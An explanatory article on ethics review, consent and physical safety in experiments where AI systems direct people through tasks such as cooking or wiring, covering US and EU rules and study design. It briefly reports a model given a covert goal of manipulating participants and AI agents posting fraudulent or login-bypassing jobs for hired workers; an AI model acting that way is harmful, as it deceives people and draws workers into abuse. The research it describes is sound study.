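# Participant safety, consent and ethics review in tests where AI directs people physically

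## What it means to test an AI that directs a person

In an AI-directed test, an AI system gives instructions and a person carries them out in the physical world. The person might make tea, assemble a table or tighten a tourniquet while researchers record the instructions, the person's actions and the result. Some groups run these tests to build better assistants. Others run them to study dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could enable serious harm, such as guiding an unskilled person through a hazardous task. Because both kinds of test involve human participants, the rules for experiments on people apply and limit how realistic the tests can be.

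### The instruction loop

*Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents* (Bellos, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that guides a person through a task. The participant wears augmented-reality glasses, which have cameras and a microphone and can display text and pictures over her view. She names a task, and the software retrieves a stored plan of its steps. It gives the first instruction by voice and on the display, and she acts. Vision software then uses the camera images to work out which step she has reached. If she has done a step out of order or taken longer than a set limit, the system starts a conversation to find out what went wrong. Otherwise, it gives the next instruction. Unlike a printed manual, the system bases each instruction on what the person has just done.

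In *ProcAgent*, Zahid, Biswas and colleagues (2026) used simple hardware, a tabletop device with a camera, a microphone and a speaker, to guide ten people through furniture assembly. The system answered spoken questions and also stepped in unasked, for instance to check that a table's legs were secure before anyone lifted it. Answers that needed only text took about two seconds, and answers that required looking at the work took about eight. An eight-second delay is fine for checking a table leg, but it could be too long to warn someone whose hand is moving toward something hot.

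Current systems do worst at timing. *FLUID* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) scored several live models, including Google's Gemini 3.8 Live, on recordings of human instructors coaching people through tasks by video. One score, from 0 to 1, measured whether a system gave the right guidance in time when a person needed it but had not asked for it. In the main comparison, every AI system scored below 0.07, while the human instructors scored above 0.88. The comparison favors the instructors because the time windows used for scoring came from annotations of their own interventions, but that can hardly explain such a large gap. Much of the difficulty was in choosing when to give guidance. When Zhao and colleagues cued Gemini at the points where someone needed help, its score on one set of recordings rose from 0.06 to 0.26. The people in the recordings could not react to the AI, so the test did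 not cover how people respond to its guidance. Zhao and colleagues accept that such systems must eventually be tested with real users, but call that prohibitively expensive.

In a question-and-answer benchmark, the model answers a fixed set of questions and a marker grades the replies, so the test leaves out the person using the model. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can miss. The researchers gave ten written medical scenarios to three language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots), and then to 1,298 people in the UK, most of whom had one of the same models to consult. The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, which was worse than a control group who searched the web or used whatever else they liked.

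Bean and colleagues used the transcripts to find where the loss occurred. People often described the case incompletely, so the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73% of conversations. Many people then left the correct suggestion out of their final answer. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may well ask better questions. Still, neither scores on medical exam questions nor a rerun with language models playing the participants predicted the loss. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) conclude more generally that safety researchers should measure what a person and a model can do together, as well as what each can do alone.

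An AI that controls a robot also differs in that its output is the movement itself. In *Assistron* (2026), a model drives a robot that tidies objects into a drawer, a box and some cups, and a person takes over at times to correct it. Testers can put a robot behind a fence, break it and repair it. A person directed by an AI can misunderstand an instruction, improvise, object or walk out. Zahid and colleagues point out that planning methods made for robots usually assume a controlled environment, unlike a living room with someone in it.

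### Propensity, compliance and competence

Suppose someone who has never replaced a ceiling lamp props up her phone with the camera on the wires and asks an AI assistant to talk her through the job. The assistant tells her to unscrew the old fitting but doesn't tell her to switch off the circuit first.

Propensity is the model's tendency to give a harmful instruction, in this case to start work on a live circuit. Testers can count such instructions over many runs. They don't strictly need a real participant for this and can use recorded footage or an actor with a script, although scripts don't reproduce all the ways real people confuse a model.

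Compliance is whether the person does what the AI tells them. A person may go to the fuse box whatever the AI says, because her father taught her to, and a correct instruction to cut the power achieves nothing if she can't be bothered to go down to the cellar. Measuring compliance requires a human participant, but the danger need not be real as long as she believes it is.

Competence is whether the guided action succeeds. If a model guides someone through installing a ceiling lamp, the lamp should light, the connections should hold and nothing should overheat a month later. A model with perfect results on propensity tests can still give instructions that leave a loose wire above the ceiling. Measuring competence requires a person to do the job, or one very like it.

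For deliberate misuse, where the harm comes from a task done well, the three multiply:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{instruction}) \times P(\text{followed} \mid \text{instruction}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{followed})$$

In a hypothetical case where a model gives the harmful instruction half the time, people follow it half the time, and one in ten of those attempts succeeds, 2.5% of all attempts end in harm. Measuring only one of these factors gives an upper bound on the risk of a single attempt and little else. People can also try again, and forty independent attempts at 2.5% each would have about a 64% chance of at least one success. An accident like the one with the lamp is worse in one respect, because it requires only bad advice and a trusting person, with no skill at the task.

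*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one of the three predicts another in persuasion, with 10,101 participants in the US, the UK and India. Participants discussed public policy, money or health with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal of winning them over. The researchers counted the model's manipulative moves, which is propensity. They separately recorded whether people changed their minds or committed themselves to act, sometimes with real money, which is close to compliance. How often the model tried to manipulate people did not consistently predict how often it succeeded. Persuading someone in a chat is very different from directing them through wiring, but the result is a reason not to infer one quantity from the other.

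Bellos and colleagues provide direct evidence on competence. Their participants made tea, prepared two snacks and applied a tourniquet, each time with the AI, with paper instructions or with only the task's name and a short goal. This is a human uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without AI help. People succeeded on 70% of first attempts with the AI, 29% with paper and 20% unaided. The share of steps with an error was similar with the AI (16%) and with paper (18%), so the AI's advantage over paper must come largely from something other than fewer errors. Perhaps the system caught the errors that would have ruined the task. The study had only twelve participants, and the language model put instructions from a stored library into conversational form, so the experiment is better evidence about step-by-step guidance than about what the model itself knows.

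### When the AI does the hiring

AI already directs people through physical tasks outside the laboratory. Of the 24 participants in *Generative Tutorial* (2026), all aged 20 to 32 and from a university population, 14 had used AI help with a physical task before the experiment. Those people presumably asked for help with something they wanted done. In February 2026, a website called RentAHuman reversed this arrangement by letting AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step work on their own, post jobs and pay people to do them. Whoever posts a job describes the task, the place and the proof required, chooses a worker, checks the proof and releases the payment.

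Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected all 303 listings that were publicly visible on 20 February, the oldest from 5 February. Each listing has an identifier showing how it reached the site. People, or software posing as people, posted 204 through a web browser. The other 99 (32.7%) came through channels made for programs: 52 with an access key and 47 through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to outside tools.

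Mehta and Deshkumar acknowledge that this does not prove an AI was acting alone in any of the 99 cases, since a person can use an access key too. They found signs of automation, such as posts seconds apart, near-identical wording and results addressed to a program on the poster's own machine. They call 32.7% a lower bound because their count would miss software that controls a web browser. The figure is a lower bound for listings posted by software, but not for listings posted by autonomous AI.

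The two researchers then independently read all the listings and marked those that looked abusive. They agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect). The suspect listings fell into six classes: credential fraud, impersonation, reconnaissance, social media manipulation, bypassing login checks and referral fraud. Median pay across all listings was $25 per worker. Some requests were merely odd, including one the researchers flagged, in which an agent account asked for someone to meet a man at a door in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold soft drink.

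Workers have no reliable way to tell who employs them. RentAHuman labelled the poster as human in 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 from the programmatic channels. The company reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks of opening, and its undated home page, *Hire humans for any task*, now gives a figure of more than 787,000 profiles. Both figures come from the company, and a profile may belong to someone who doesn't take jobs. Liability for what an AI tells a hired person to do is a further problem. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) approaches it through agency law, the law of acting on another's behalf.

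Mehta and Deshkumar's evidence is about requests. They could not read the private messages between posters and workers, so they learned little about compliance and even less about competence. In their one experiment, one of them answered a listing by following a public Instagram page and sending in a screenshot, but was never paid. They would have had to post a harmful request to find out whether workers would carry it out.

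### Realism against safety

The central conflict in this kind of testing is that the closer a test comes to the danger it is meant to measure, the more it exposes participants and bystanders to that danger. The most informative version of the lamp test would have a live circuit, a stranger who thinks the job is real and an assistant free to make mistakes. It could also kill her or start a fire that spreads beyond her home.

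At most universities and companies, such a plan would need approval from an institutional review board (IRB), called a research ethics committee in many countries, which reviews research on people before it starts. Mehta and Deshkumar had no institution, so they had no such review. Bellos and colleagues had IRB approval before they began, and it covered the tourniquet. Akbulut and colleagues worked under a Google DeepMind committee chaired by independent academics. They consider it indefensible to induce real harm in an experiment, so they used milder outcomes as a sign of worse ones.

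Each way of making the lamp test acceptable changes what it measures. The committee will want informed consent, which means that a person agrees voluntarily to take part after hearing what a reasonable person would want to know. But a woman who has heard that the assistant may give bad advice will watch for it and comply less. The researchers could instead use deception, which means misleading participants about the study's purpose or what is really happening, or withholding that information. They might also have a confederate, someone who works for the researchers but appears to be an ordinary participant or bystander, play an impatient landlord. The woman would then behave more naturally, but her consent would be less informed.

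Testers could instead remove the danger by giving the participant a benign proxy task, a harmless task that requires the same skills as the dangerous one, such as wiring a lamp to a small battery. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend proxies because of the ethical limits on "live-fire" trials, but concede that performance on a proxy does not always predict performance on the real task.

Such a test may fall short on two kinds of validity, which *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) defines for studies of AI assistance. Construct validity is how far a test measures what it is meant to measure. A test with the battery lamp, meant to show how someone behaves around mains voltage, may instead measure patience with small screws. External validity is how far a result holds for other people, places and circumstances. Bellos and colleagues' participants were students aged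 19 to 29, working in one room, and nobody was bleeding. Their success rate with the tourniquet may not carry over to a frightened passer-by at the roadside.

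## Ethics review and informed consent

In the United States, whether a committee has to approve something like the lamp test depends mostly on who pays for it. The Common Rule, the federal regulation on research with human participants, applies to research that a federal department or agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. The current text is in *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017) in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. A university working on a federal grant has to comply, and agencies may not fund studies that don't. A company that funds its own test usually isn't covered, even if the test is dangerous.

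Medicine is a partial exception because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has its own rules for human studies of the products it regulates, which could include an AI that guides someone through first aid. The FDA proposed bringing its rules into line with the Common Rule in September 2022 but never finalized the change, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's questions for lawmakers about AI all concern personal data, namely who may reuse it and how easily software can re-identify people. Nobody seems to have revised the Common Rule to account for AI that directs participants' physical actions, such as picking up a knife.

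### Review without federal money

The Common Rule does not override state laws that give participants extra protection, and the most relevant are those of Maryland, California and New York. Maryland's 2002 statute is the broadest, applying the federal regulations to all research on people in the state, regardless of who funds it. California's statute covers medical experiments, such as those that damage tissue or use a drug or device on someone, and entitles participants to a written bill of rights. It is unlikely to cover a cooking test, though a tourniquet study comes closer to qualifying. New York's public health law covers physical or psychological intervention upon a participant's body, and requires written consent and a review committee unless the study already complies with federal rules. It is unclear whether spoken instructions to chop an onion count as such an intervention. A company's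 duties could therefore differ considerably depending on the state where it runs the test.

Publication rules apply to companies in every state, but only if they want to publish. Medical journals commonly require authors to name the committee that approved a study on people. AI conferences took this up late, as *Human Participants in AI Research* (McKee, 2023) documented. McKee, a researcher at Google DeepMind, used a language model to read the papers from two large conferences, NeurIPS for 2021 and 2022 and AAAI for 2021 to 2023. Roughly 9% of the papers had collected new data from people. Of those, 25.8% reported independent ethics review, 17.5% reported consent and 24.6% reported paying participants. Among these papers, 53.6% of those at NeurIPS reported ethics review, compared with 9.9% at AAAI. A team may have had a review without mentioning it, so the figures measure reporting and only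 indirectly reflect conduct. They also predate all the AI-directed tests described above.

Journals cannot enforce ethics requirements on studies that stay private. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 human uplift studies with the researchers who ran them, and seven of the studies looked in some way at worst-case misuse. Those researchers did not expect to publish three of the 16, for proprietary or security reasons.

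A company without its own ethics committee can pay a commercial IRB to review its studies. The Common Rule allows an institution to rely on an outside board if the two put in writing who is responsible for what. Board members may not take part in reviewing a project in which they have a conflicting interest, but this rule doesn't address the board's own interest in keeping a customer who could take the next study elsewhere.

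Otherwise, participants' protection depends on company policy. For example, a Google DeepMind committee reviewed Akbulut and colleagues' persuasion experiments. The committee's independent chairs are a real safeguard, but a company can change or drop its own policy at any time. McKee also points to the imbalance between a technology company and the people it tests. Companies may ask participants to sign confidentiality agreements. Even if an agreement lets participants report harm, its legal language may make them fear a lawsuit or the loss of their pay, so they may not report a danger.

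### Testing outside the laboratory in Europe

In the European Union, the rules depend on the AI's purpose and where the test takes place. Article 60 of the EU AI Act covers real-world tests of high-risk AI systems outside regulatory sandboxes, which are trial schemes run by public authorities. "Real-world" means outside a laboratory or other simulated environment, so a participant's home counts but a test kitchen on a campus probably doesn't.

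The provider, normally the company that developed the system, must write a testing plan and get it approved by the national market surveillance authority, the body that enforces product rules. If the authority has not answered within 30 days, the provider may go ahead, unless national law rules out silent approval. The provider must register the test, have a base or a legal representative in the EU, protect participants who are vulnerable because of age or disability, and have qualified people oversee the work. The test can last six months, and the provider can extend it by another six. Any ethics review that national law requires still applies.

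Article 60 also requires that people can effectively reverse and disregard the system's output. This makes sense for software that scores loan applications but is harder to apply to physical instructions. A participant can disregard an instruction to lift a hot pan, but if she follows it, nobody can reverse the burn. A strict authority could read the condition as ruling out any instruction that might cause lasting injury.

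Under the EU AI Act, participants must give informed consent, except in some law-enforcement tests, and can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. Article 61 requires the provider to tell them beforehand about the test's nature, objectives, conditions and expected length, any possible inconvenience, and their right to refuse or leave. The provider must also explain how to have the AI's output reversed or disregarded, and supply the test's registration number and a contact. The consent must be dated and documented, and the participant must receive a copy. The term "inconvenience" understates the injuries possible in a workshop, whereas the Common Rule explicitly requires a description of any reasonably foreseeable risks or discomforts.

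The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the main obligations for high-risk systems but widened the testing rules. Article 60 originally covered only the systems in the Act's Annex III, a list of sensitive uses such as hiring, education and law enforcement. It now also covers AI in products regulated by the safety laws in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices. A new provision, the EU AI Act's *Article 60a*, lets member states set up testing schemes for products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft. Those schemes must keep most of Article 60's conditions, including consent, but are not required to keep the one about reversing and disregarding output. The wider rules became applicable on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing and AI regulatory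 sandbox*. The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 61.

Few tests of dangerous capability will come under these articles. A chatbot that explains cooking is not high-risk under the Act just because cooking can cause burns. The Act also defines real-world testing as testing a system for its intended purpose, and no company intends its model to help an unskilled person cause serious harm. An AI that picks people for paid jobs, as agents on RentAHuman do, is more likely to be covered, since hiring is in Annex III. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows two further limits. The Act does not apply to systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It also does not apply to research and testing before a system reaches the market, unless the testing happens in real-world conditions.

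### From a sandwich to hot oil

Suppose a university team with a federal grant wants to test how well an AI voice can guide people who have never cooked. In its first plan, an adult spends fifteen minutes in a test kitchen making a sandwich from ready-cut ingredients with a plastic spreader. A camera records her, and nobody eats the sandwich.

The plan goes to the university's IRB, which must have at least five members, including at least one person with mainly scientific concerns, one with mainly nonscientific concerns and one with no tie to the university. The board first decides whether the study is research on people. The eCFR defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". The sandwich study qualifies because the team wants to draw conclusions about novices in general. A company that watched the same woman only to fix a fault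 in its app could argue that it was not doing research.

The rule also applies only to research with a human subject, meaning a living person about whom the researchers obtain information, for instance by interacting with her or changing her surroundings. A team that plays staged footage to a model and counts its bad instructions may have no human subject. Operational activities that an agency authorizes in support of intelligence, defense or other national security missions are not research under the rule, an exclusion that could matter for governments that test dangerous capabilities themselves.

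Next comes the question of whether the study is exempt. The Common Rule exempts "benign behavioral interventions", which have to meet all of these conditions:

- The participant is an adult and agrees in advance to the intervention and to the collection of information.
- The researchers collect information only through spoken or written responses, including typed data, or through audiovisual recording.
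- The intervention is brief, harmless, painless and not physically invasive. It is unlikely to have a significant and lasting bad effect, and the researchers have no reason to think participants will find it offensive or embarrassing.
- Nobody can readily identify participants from the records; or disclosing their responses would not reasonably expose them to legal liability or damage their finances, job prospects, education or reputation; or an IRB has checked the privacy protections in a limited review. One of the three is enough.
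- If the researchers deceive participants about the nature or purpose of the study, the participants have agreed beforehand to take part on those terms.
- Prisoners take part only incidentally, in a study aimed at a broader population.

The regulation's examples of benign behavioral interventions are playing an online game, solving puzzles in noisy conditions and dividing a small sum of cash with someone else. The exemption is for research that IRB review would probably do little to make safer, according to *Recommendations on Benign Behavioral Intervention* (2017) by SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health department. Oregon State University's *Benign Behavioral Interventions* adds that a study is not exempt if a legal representative must decide for the participant, and that a more complex intervention requires the participant to understand more.

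The sandwich study should qualify for the exemption. Adding a heart-rate strap would disqualify it, because the readings are neither responses nor an audiovisual recording. The "harmless" condition is harder to meet, since the AI improvises and might tell the participant to fetch a bread knife from the drawer. The team can't guarantee what the AI will say, but it can empty the drawers beforehand, so the exemption depends more on what is in the kitchen than on the script.

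In the second plan, she chops an onion with a sharp knife and boils pasta. She could cut or scald herself, so the study is no longer exempt, and the board has to decide whether it involves more than minimal risk. Risk is minimal if the likelihood and size of the expected harm are no greater than in ordinary daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations. If the risk is minimal and the study also fits a category on a federal list, the chair or one experienced member can approve it without a meeting, although only the full board can turn it down. The board can also waive the signed consent form for some minimal-risk studies. If the risk is more than minimal, the team must tell participants whether compensation and medical treatment are available if they are injured.

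Many people chop onions every day, and some of them cut themselves. The definition of minimal risk compares a study's risks with those of daily life but doesn't specify whose, and a knife that is routine for a line cook may be unfamiliar to someone who rarely cooks. The AI also adds risks, since it might hurry the participant or start talking when they need to watch the blade. Some people already use AI guidance for physical tasks. If that comes to count as daily life, the threshold for minimal risk can rise without anyone becoming safer. Most boards would probably accept chopping an onion as minimal risk if someone trained in first aid were in the room, but two sensible boards could disagree.

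The third plan has her deep-fry the onion in hot oil. That is more than minimal risk for a novice following a voice she has never heard before, so a majority of the members present at a full meeting of the review board must approve the study. They must find that it meets every criterion in section 46.111 of the eCFR text. These criteria include fair selection of participants, extra safeguards for people who are vulnerable to pressure, consent, privacy and, where appropriate, monitoring of the data for safety. The members will mostly argue about the two criteria on risk.

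The team has to minimize risks by using procedures that are consistent with sound research design and don't expose participants to risk unnecessarily. For example, a board member can ask why a test uses hot oil. Cold oil would be enough to test whether the AI gives its instructions in the right order. But testing whether people can follow a warning while oil is spitting at them needs hot oil, and the rule does not require the board to insist on a change that would make the study useless. A team that wants realism therefore has to explain what each hazard adds to the evidence.

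The remaining risks must also be reasonable in relation to the benefits to participants and the importance of the knowledge gained. Here the participant gets a cooking lesson, so the justification depends almost entirely on the knowledge. Curiosity about AI and frying would be a weak reason to accept the risks. Evidence that an assistant already used in many homes gives its warnings too late would be a much stronger one, and the board might then approve the plan with changes.

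The fourth plan sends participants home to fry alone, with an assistant the team has set to omit safety warnings. The board should refuse. Nobody could step in if the oil caught fire, and the team could learn most of what it wants from a supervised simulation. The board must give its reasons in writing and let the researchers respond, but university officials cannot approve a study that the IRB has not. Oddly, the criteria for approval cover only risks to participants. The regulation would cover the neighbors upstairs only after something went wrong, when researchers must report unanticipated problems involving risks "to subjects or others". It's hard to imagine a board ignoring the neighbors until then, but the regulation doesn't require it to consider them sooner.

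Approval also applies to a particular study, and the researchers must get the board's agreement before they change it, except to remove an immediate hazard. This is harder with AI because the model may change during the study. A researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues noticed that a model began refusing more requests after an update, and the earlier version was no longer available. In a kitchen test, an unannounced update could change the spoken instructions between sessions. A board can reasonably require a fixed version of the model or, if the provider won't supply one, a pause and a fresh set of checks whenever the team detects a change.

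### Dangers that the board does not weigh

Under Section 46.111, a board weighing a study's risks should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained in the research, such as effects on public policy. So if a test of dangerous capability shows that an AI can guide an unskilled person through a hazardous task, the board is not supposed to consider what a malicious reader might do with that finding.

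There is a good case for this limit. An IRB exists to protect the people in the study, and its members have no special ability to predict how society will use a result. Without the limit, members who disliked a likely conclusion could block the research by calling it dangerous. But the rule is lopsided, because the importance of the knowledge counts as a benefit while harm from its misuse doesn't count as a risk. A study of a more alarming capability is therefore easier to justify, because learning about that capability is more important.

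In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices safety training and then tested whether language models helped them with laboratory work. For a trial like this, the federal criteria cover the novices' safety in the laboratory, but not whether it is wise to give them this practice or whether a detailed account of where they got stuck would help someone who intends harm.

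Some studies add a separate advisory board to deal with such questions. Its members can include specialists in the hazard, who are rare on an ordinary IRB, and they can advise on which tasks to allow, whom to recruit and what to leave out of the published paper. The Common Rule gives these boards no authority, so they have only the power that the research team or its funder agrees to in advance. Their caution about publication can also leave readers without the details they need to judge how much a result shows. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees complained that companies' published summaries often leave out whether participants had a day or a week for the task.

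### Consent to instructions that do not exist yet

In an AI-directed test, the model writes its instructions during the task, after participants have signed the consent form. Participants therefore agree to follow instructions that do not exist yet, whereas in most experiments the researchers know what they will ask people to do and can describe it on the form.

This is hard to reconcile with the Common Rule, which requires researchers seeking consent to describe the procedures as well as the foreseeable risks. The rule allows "broad consent" to future research that nobody can yet describe, but only for research on stored personal information and biological samples. Researchers can add a statement that a procedure may involve risks they can't currently foresee. That helps with a drug whose dose is fixed and whose side effects are uncertain, but it helps less when the procedure itself is unknown.

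An honest consent form would open with something like "An AI will tell you what to do. We have limited what it can ask, but we do not know exactly what it will say." This informs the participant accurately but also makes her more careful. Researchers can reduce this problem in several ways, but each affects the compliance they are trying to measure.

They can ask for consent to a bounded class of actions. The kitchen form might list cutting vegetables, using the hob and lifting up to five kilograms, and rule out eating anything or touching the wiring. A person listening in, or a software filter, stops any instruction outside the list before the participant hears it. The team can log the blocked instructions, so the evidence about the model's propensity survives. The evidence about compliance is narrower. In place of $P(\text{followed} \mid \text{instruction})$, the team measures

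$$P(\text{followed} \mid \text{instruction},\ \text{permitted})$$

and gets no information about what people would do with the instructions it blocked, which may be the ones that matter most. Compliance inside the list is probably too high as well. She has seen a university approve these actions, and may follow an odd instruction because she trusts the university.

Asking for consent again before each risky step gives a participant much better information, because the instruction now exists and she can decide about the actual pan and oil in front of her. But the question also acts as a warning, since it interrupts her, gives her time to think and suggests that the researchers are worried. Even a small effect on whether people follow instructions adds up over a long task. If people would follow each of ten risky steps 99% of the time, about 90% would finish, since $0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$.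 If a prompt lowered the figure for each step to 95%, only about 60% would finish. The delay can also spoil the work, because oil keeps heating while someone reads a question.

Researchers could put the same question before some harmless steps, so that it no longer marks out the dangerous ones. Alternatively, they could give the prompts to a random half of the participants and compare the two groups. This comparison is possible only if the ethics board accepts that the other half can do without prompts, and the board may well not accept this for steps with a serious risk of injury.

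The least intrusive safeguard is the right to stop at any time without penalty, which researchers must give participants under both the Common Rule and the EU AI Act. It doesn't interrupt the task, and a participant's decision to continue or stop is a measure of compliance. However, the right does little for someone who doesn't recognize the danger, so it protects people least when the AI's advice is bad in a way that only an expert would notice. Participants may also need a safe way to stop partway through a task. The Common Rule provides, where appropriate, for telling them about procedures for "orderly termination", which in a cooking test means having someone else turn off the gas.

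The right to stop can bias the results in either direction. A worker hired through RentAHuman who refuses an instruction may lose the fee, while a participant who refuses must not lose anything she is entitled to, so refusing is easier in the study than outside it. But people in a university kitchen tend to assume that nobody would let them come to harm, which makes it easier to obey. Without a comparison group, researchers can't tell which effect is larger.

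For most tests, the best compromise seems to be for participants to consent to a bounded class of actions, with a right to stop, and to renew consent only for steps that clearly exceed everyday risk. The consent form may still have to change partway through. If the AI gives the seventh participant a dangerous instruction that nobody had foreseen, the risk becomes foreseeable, and the eighth must be told about it before she signs. She and later participants will be more wary than the first seven, so the team will have to analyze the two groups separately or start again. Published results should therefore include the consent form's wording and the date of any change to it.

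### Payment and employees

The Common Rule does not set a rate of pay for participants, but it requires researchers to seek consent in circumstances that minimize coercion or undue influence, and review boards have to apply this standard to payments. Compensating someone for an afternoon is acceptable, but a payment large enough to make a person short of rent ignore the risk of a burn is a problem. The regulation lists economically disadvantaged people among those who may need additional safeguards.

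How a team pays participants matters as much as how much it pays. If the kitchen study pays $60 only to people who finish, someone frightened by an instruction at minute fifty loses $60 by refusing, and the team would be measuring what people will do for money. Paying for time, including the time of people who leave early, keeps the right to stop meaningful, but it also makes the study less like paid work, where pay often depends on finishing. A team that wants to study this pressure could attach a small bonus to a harmless step and measure how much compliance rises, though it would have to be careful about extending the result to larger sums and worse risks.

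Employees are convenient participants for an AI company because they are on site, have signed confidentiality agreements and can be shown an unreleased model. They may also be vulnerable to coercion or undue influence, since a request from one's employer is hard to refuse. The Common Rule does not name employees in its examples of people vulnerable in this way, but the list is open-ended. Reasonable precautions include having someone outside the employee's chain of command do the recruiting, and keeping managers from learning who took part, declined or withdrew.

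Those records can also disqualify the study from exemption. A video of an engineer ignoring a safety warning, or refusing to trust the company's product, could plausibly damage her prospects at work. If viewers can identify her, the team can no longer claim that disclosure would be harmless, and it needs at least a limited IRB review of its privacy protections. Employees are also poor substitutes for the public. Someone who helped build the assistant knows how it tends to fail and may catch a bad instruction that a customer would follow. She may also guess the study's purpose and try to make the product look good.

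## Physical hazard and how a test is supervised

In August 2025, the AI company Anthropic split eight of its researchers and engineers into two teams and asked each to program a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball. One team could use Anthropic's model, Claude, and the other could not. *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that the team with Claude told its robot to walk at one meter per second for five seconds, without noticing that the other team's table was less than five meters away. The organizer grabbed the robot and switched it off before it hurt anyone. Claude had written much of the control program, but Anthropic attributes the near-collision to the team's arithmetic.

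The program worked as intended and the speed was only a walking pace. The danger came from a number that was wrong for that room. People still chose the robot's movements in Project Fetch, so it was not quite an AI-directed test. When the AI chooses the next action, the organizers know even less beforehand about what will happen.

### Why the hazard is hard to bound

In an ordinary experiment, researchers write the procedure first and then do a hazard analysis. For each step, they list what could hurt someone, estimate how likely and how bad the harm would be, and decide how to prevent it. In an AI-directed test, the model writes the steps as it goes. The team can analyze the room and the tools, but it has to guess the order in which the participant will use them and what she will combine.

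The model may also misread the scene. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, October 2026) gives the example of a robot moving a desk lamp whose cord has caught around the handle of a glass pitcher. The robot can avoid touching the pitcher and still drag it off the table. A person following spoken instructions could do the same. The danger comes from how two objects are connected, and a kitchen with thirty objects has 435 pairs. Some hazards don't show up on camera, since a hot glass can look just like a cold one.

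Tests of dangerous capability often need novices, so experienced people are the least useful participants even though they could best protect themselves. For example, an experienced cook would hesitate if a voice told her to add wet potatoes to smoking oil, but a novice would have no particular reason to.

Finally, the harm may come before anyone can react. *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026), a set of 438 generated videos of household hazards, marks the moment when movement toward danger becomes visible, the point of no return and the impact. It sets the deadline for intervening at 200 milliseconds before the point of no return. A machine might manage to brake in that time, but nobody can say "stop" and have another person obey. For a human supervisor, the condition is roughly

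$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} < t_{\text{no return}} - t_{\text{first sign}}$$

The time between the first visible sign of danger and the accident varies a great deal. *PaSBench-Video* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes one clip in which an infant starts climbing a crib rail about eight seconds before falling, and another in which a cyclist is struck 1.5 seconds after the first visible sign. A supervisor has a fair chance of preventing the first accident and almost no chance of preventing the second, so the team has to deal with fast hazards before the session starts.

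### Limits, training and filters

Limits on tools and materials are the most dependable safeguard because they work even when everyone is distracted. The team can lock away the bread knife, use a hob that cuts out at a set temperature and put out only a little oil. It often helps to reduce a hazard instead of removing it. A small amount of hot oil still spits and frightens people. If Anthropic had capped its robot at 0.3 meters per second, the same mistaken command would have moved it only a meter and a half. The drawback is that some problems appear only at full speed or full quantity, and participants may relax when they notice that everything sharp is gone.

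Safety training is harder to provide without affecting the result. Any responsible team will provide it, as Hong and colleagues did. But a participant who has just learned never to leave hot oil unattended will probably ignore an AI that tells her to answer the door. Training can lower compliance with bad instructions and raise competence at the task, so the result applies to trained novices. In a human uplift study, both groups should get the same training, but the measured benefit of the AI may shrink because the group without the AI also knows more. One compromise is to teach the emergency responses (where the fire blanket is, how to turn off the gas, which word ends the session) and say as little as possible about the task.

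The team can also check each instruction before the participant hears it. *Physical Agentic AI* (2026) tested such a check on robots. A language model planned the work, and separate software inspected each command before passing it on. The software blocked all eight faults that the researchers had planted and stopped nothing it should have let through. Versions of the system that had the same knowledge of the robots' abilities, but no power to block commands, stopped none of the eight. This is a good reason to put the check outside the model rather than rely on rules in its prompt. But with only eight faults tested, the 95% confidence interval for the share caught runs from 68% to 100%, so the software could be missing almost a third.

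Filtering speech to a person is more difficult, because "pour it in now" is safe or dangerous depending on what is in the pan. The filter also has to interpret the scene, and may make the same mistake as the instructing model. Zahid and colleagues' furniture assistant was already slow when it had to look at the work, and a second check would lengthen the wait. As with a list of permitted actions, the team also loses some evidence about compliance.

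### The supervisor

When a task carries more than a minor risk of burns or cuts, someone in the room should have the power to stop the session. That person needs a clear view, a hand near the cut-off switch, enough knowledge of the task to recognize trouble early, and no other job to do. Nobody, including the lead researcher, should be able to overrule a stop.

A visible supervisor makes participants either bolder, because they assume someone will catch their mistakes, or more careful, because someone is watching. Moving the supervisor behind a window or into the next room makes the setting more natural but adds seconds to the supervisor's response. That delay may be acceptable for slow hazards, such as a pan left on a low heat, but not for hot oil.

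Stopping can itself cause an accident. In an experiment described by Tsai and colleagues, a robot arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds but tilted the water by 22.3 degrees and spilled it. When the controller took the liquid's motion into account, the arm needed 0.87 seconds to stop and the tilt fell to 5.3 degrees. A person carrying a hot pan who hears a sudden shout may stop less safely than the arm did. The team should therefore plan a safe way to stop at each stage of the task, such as setting the pan on a cold ring and stepping back, and let participants practice it.

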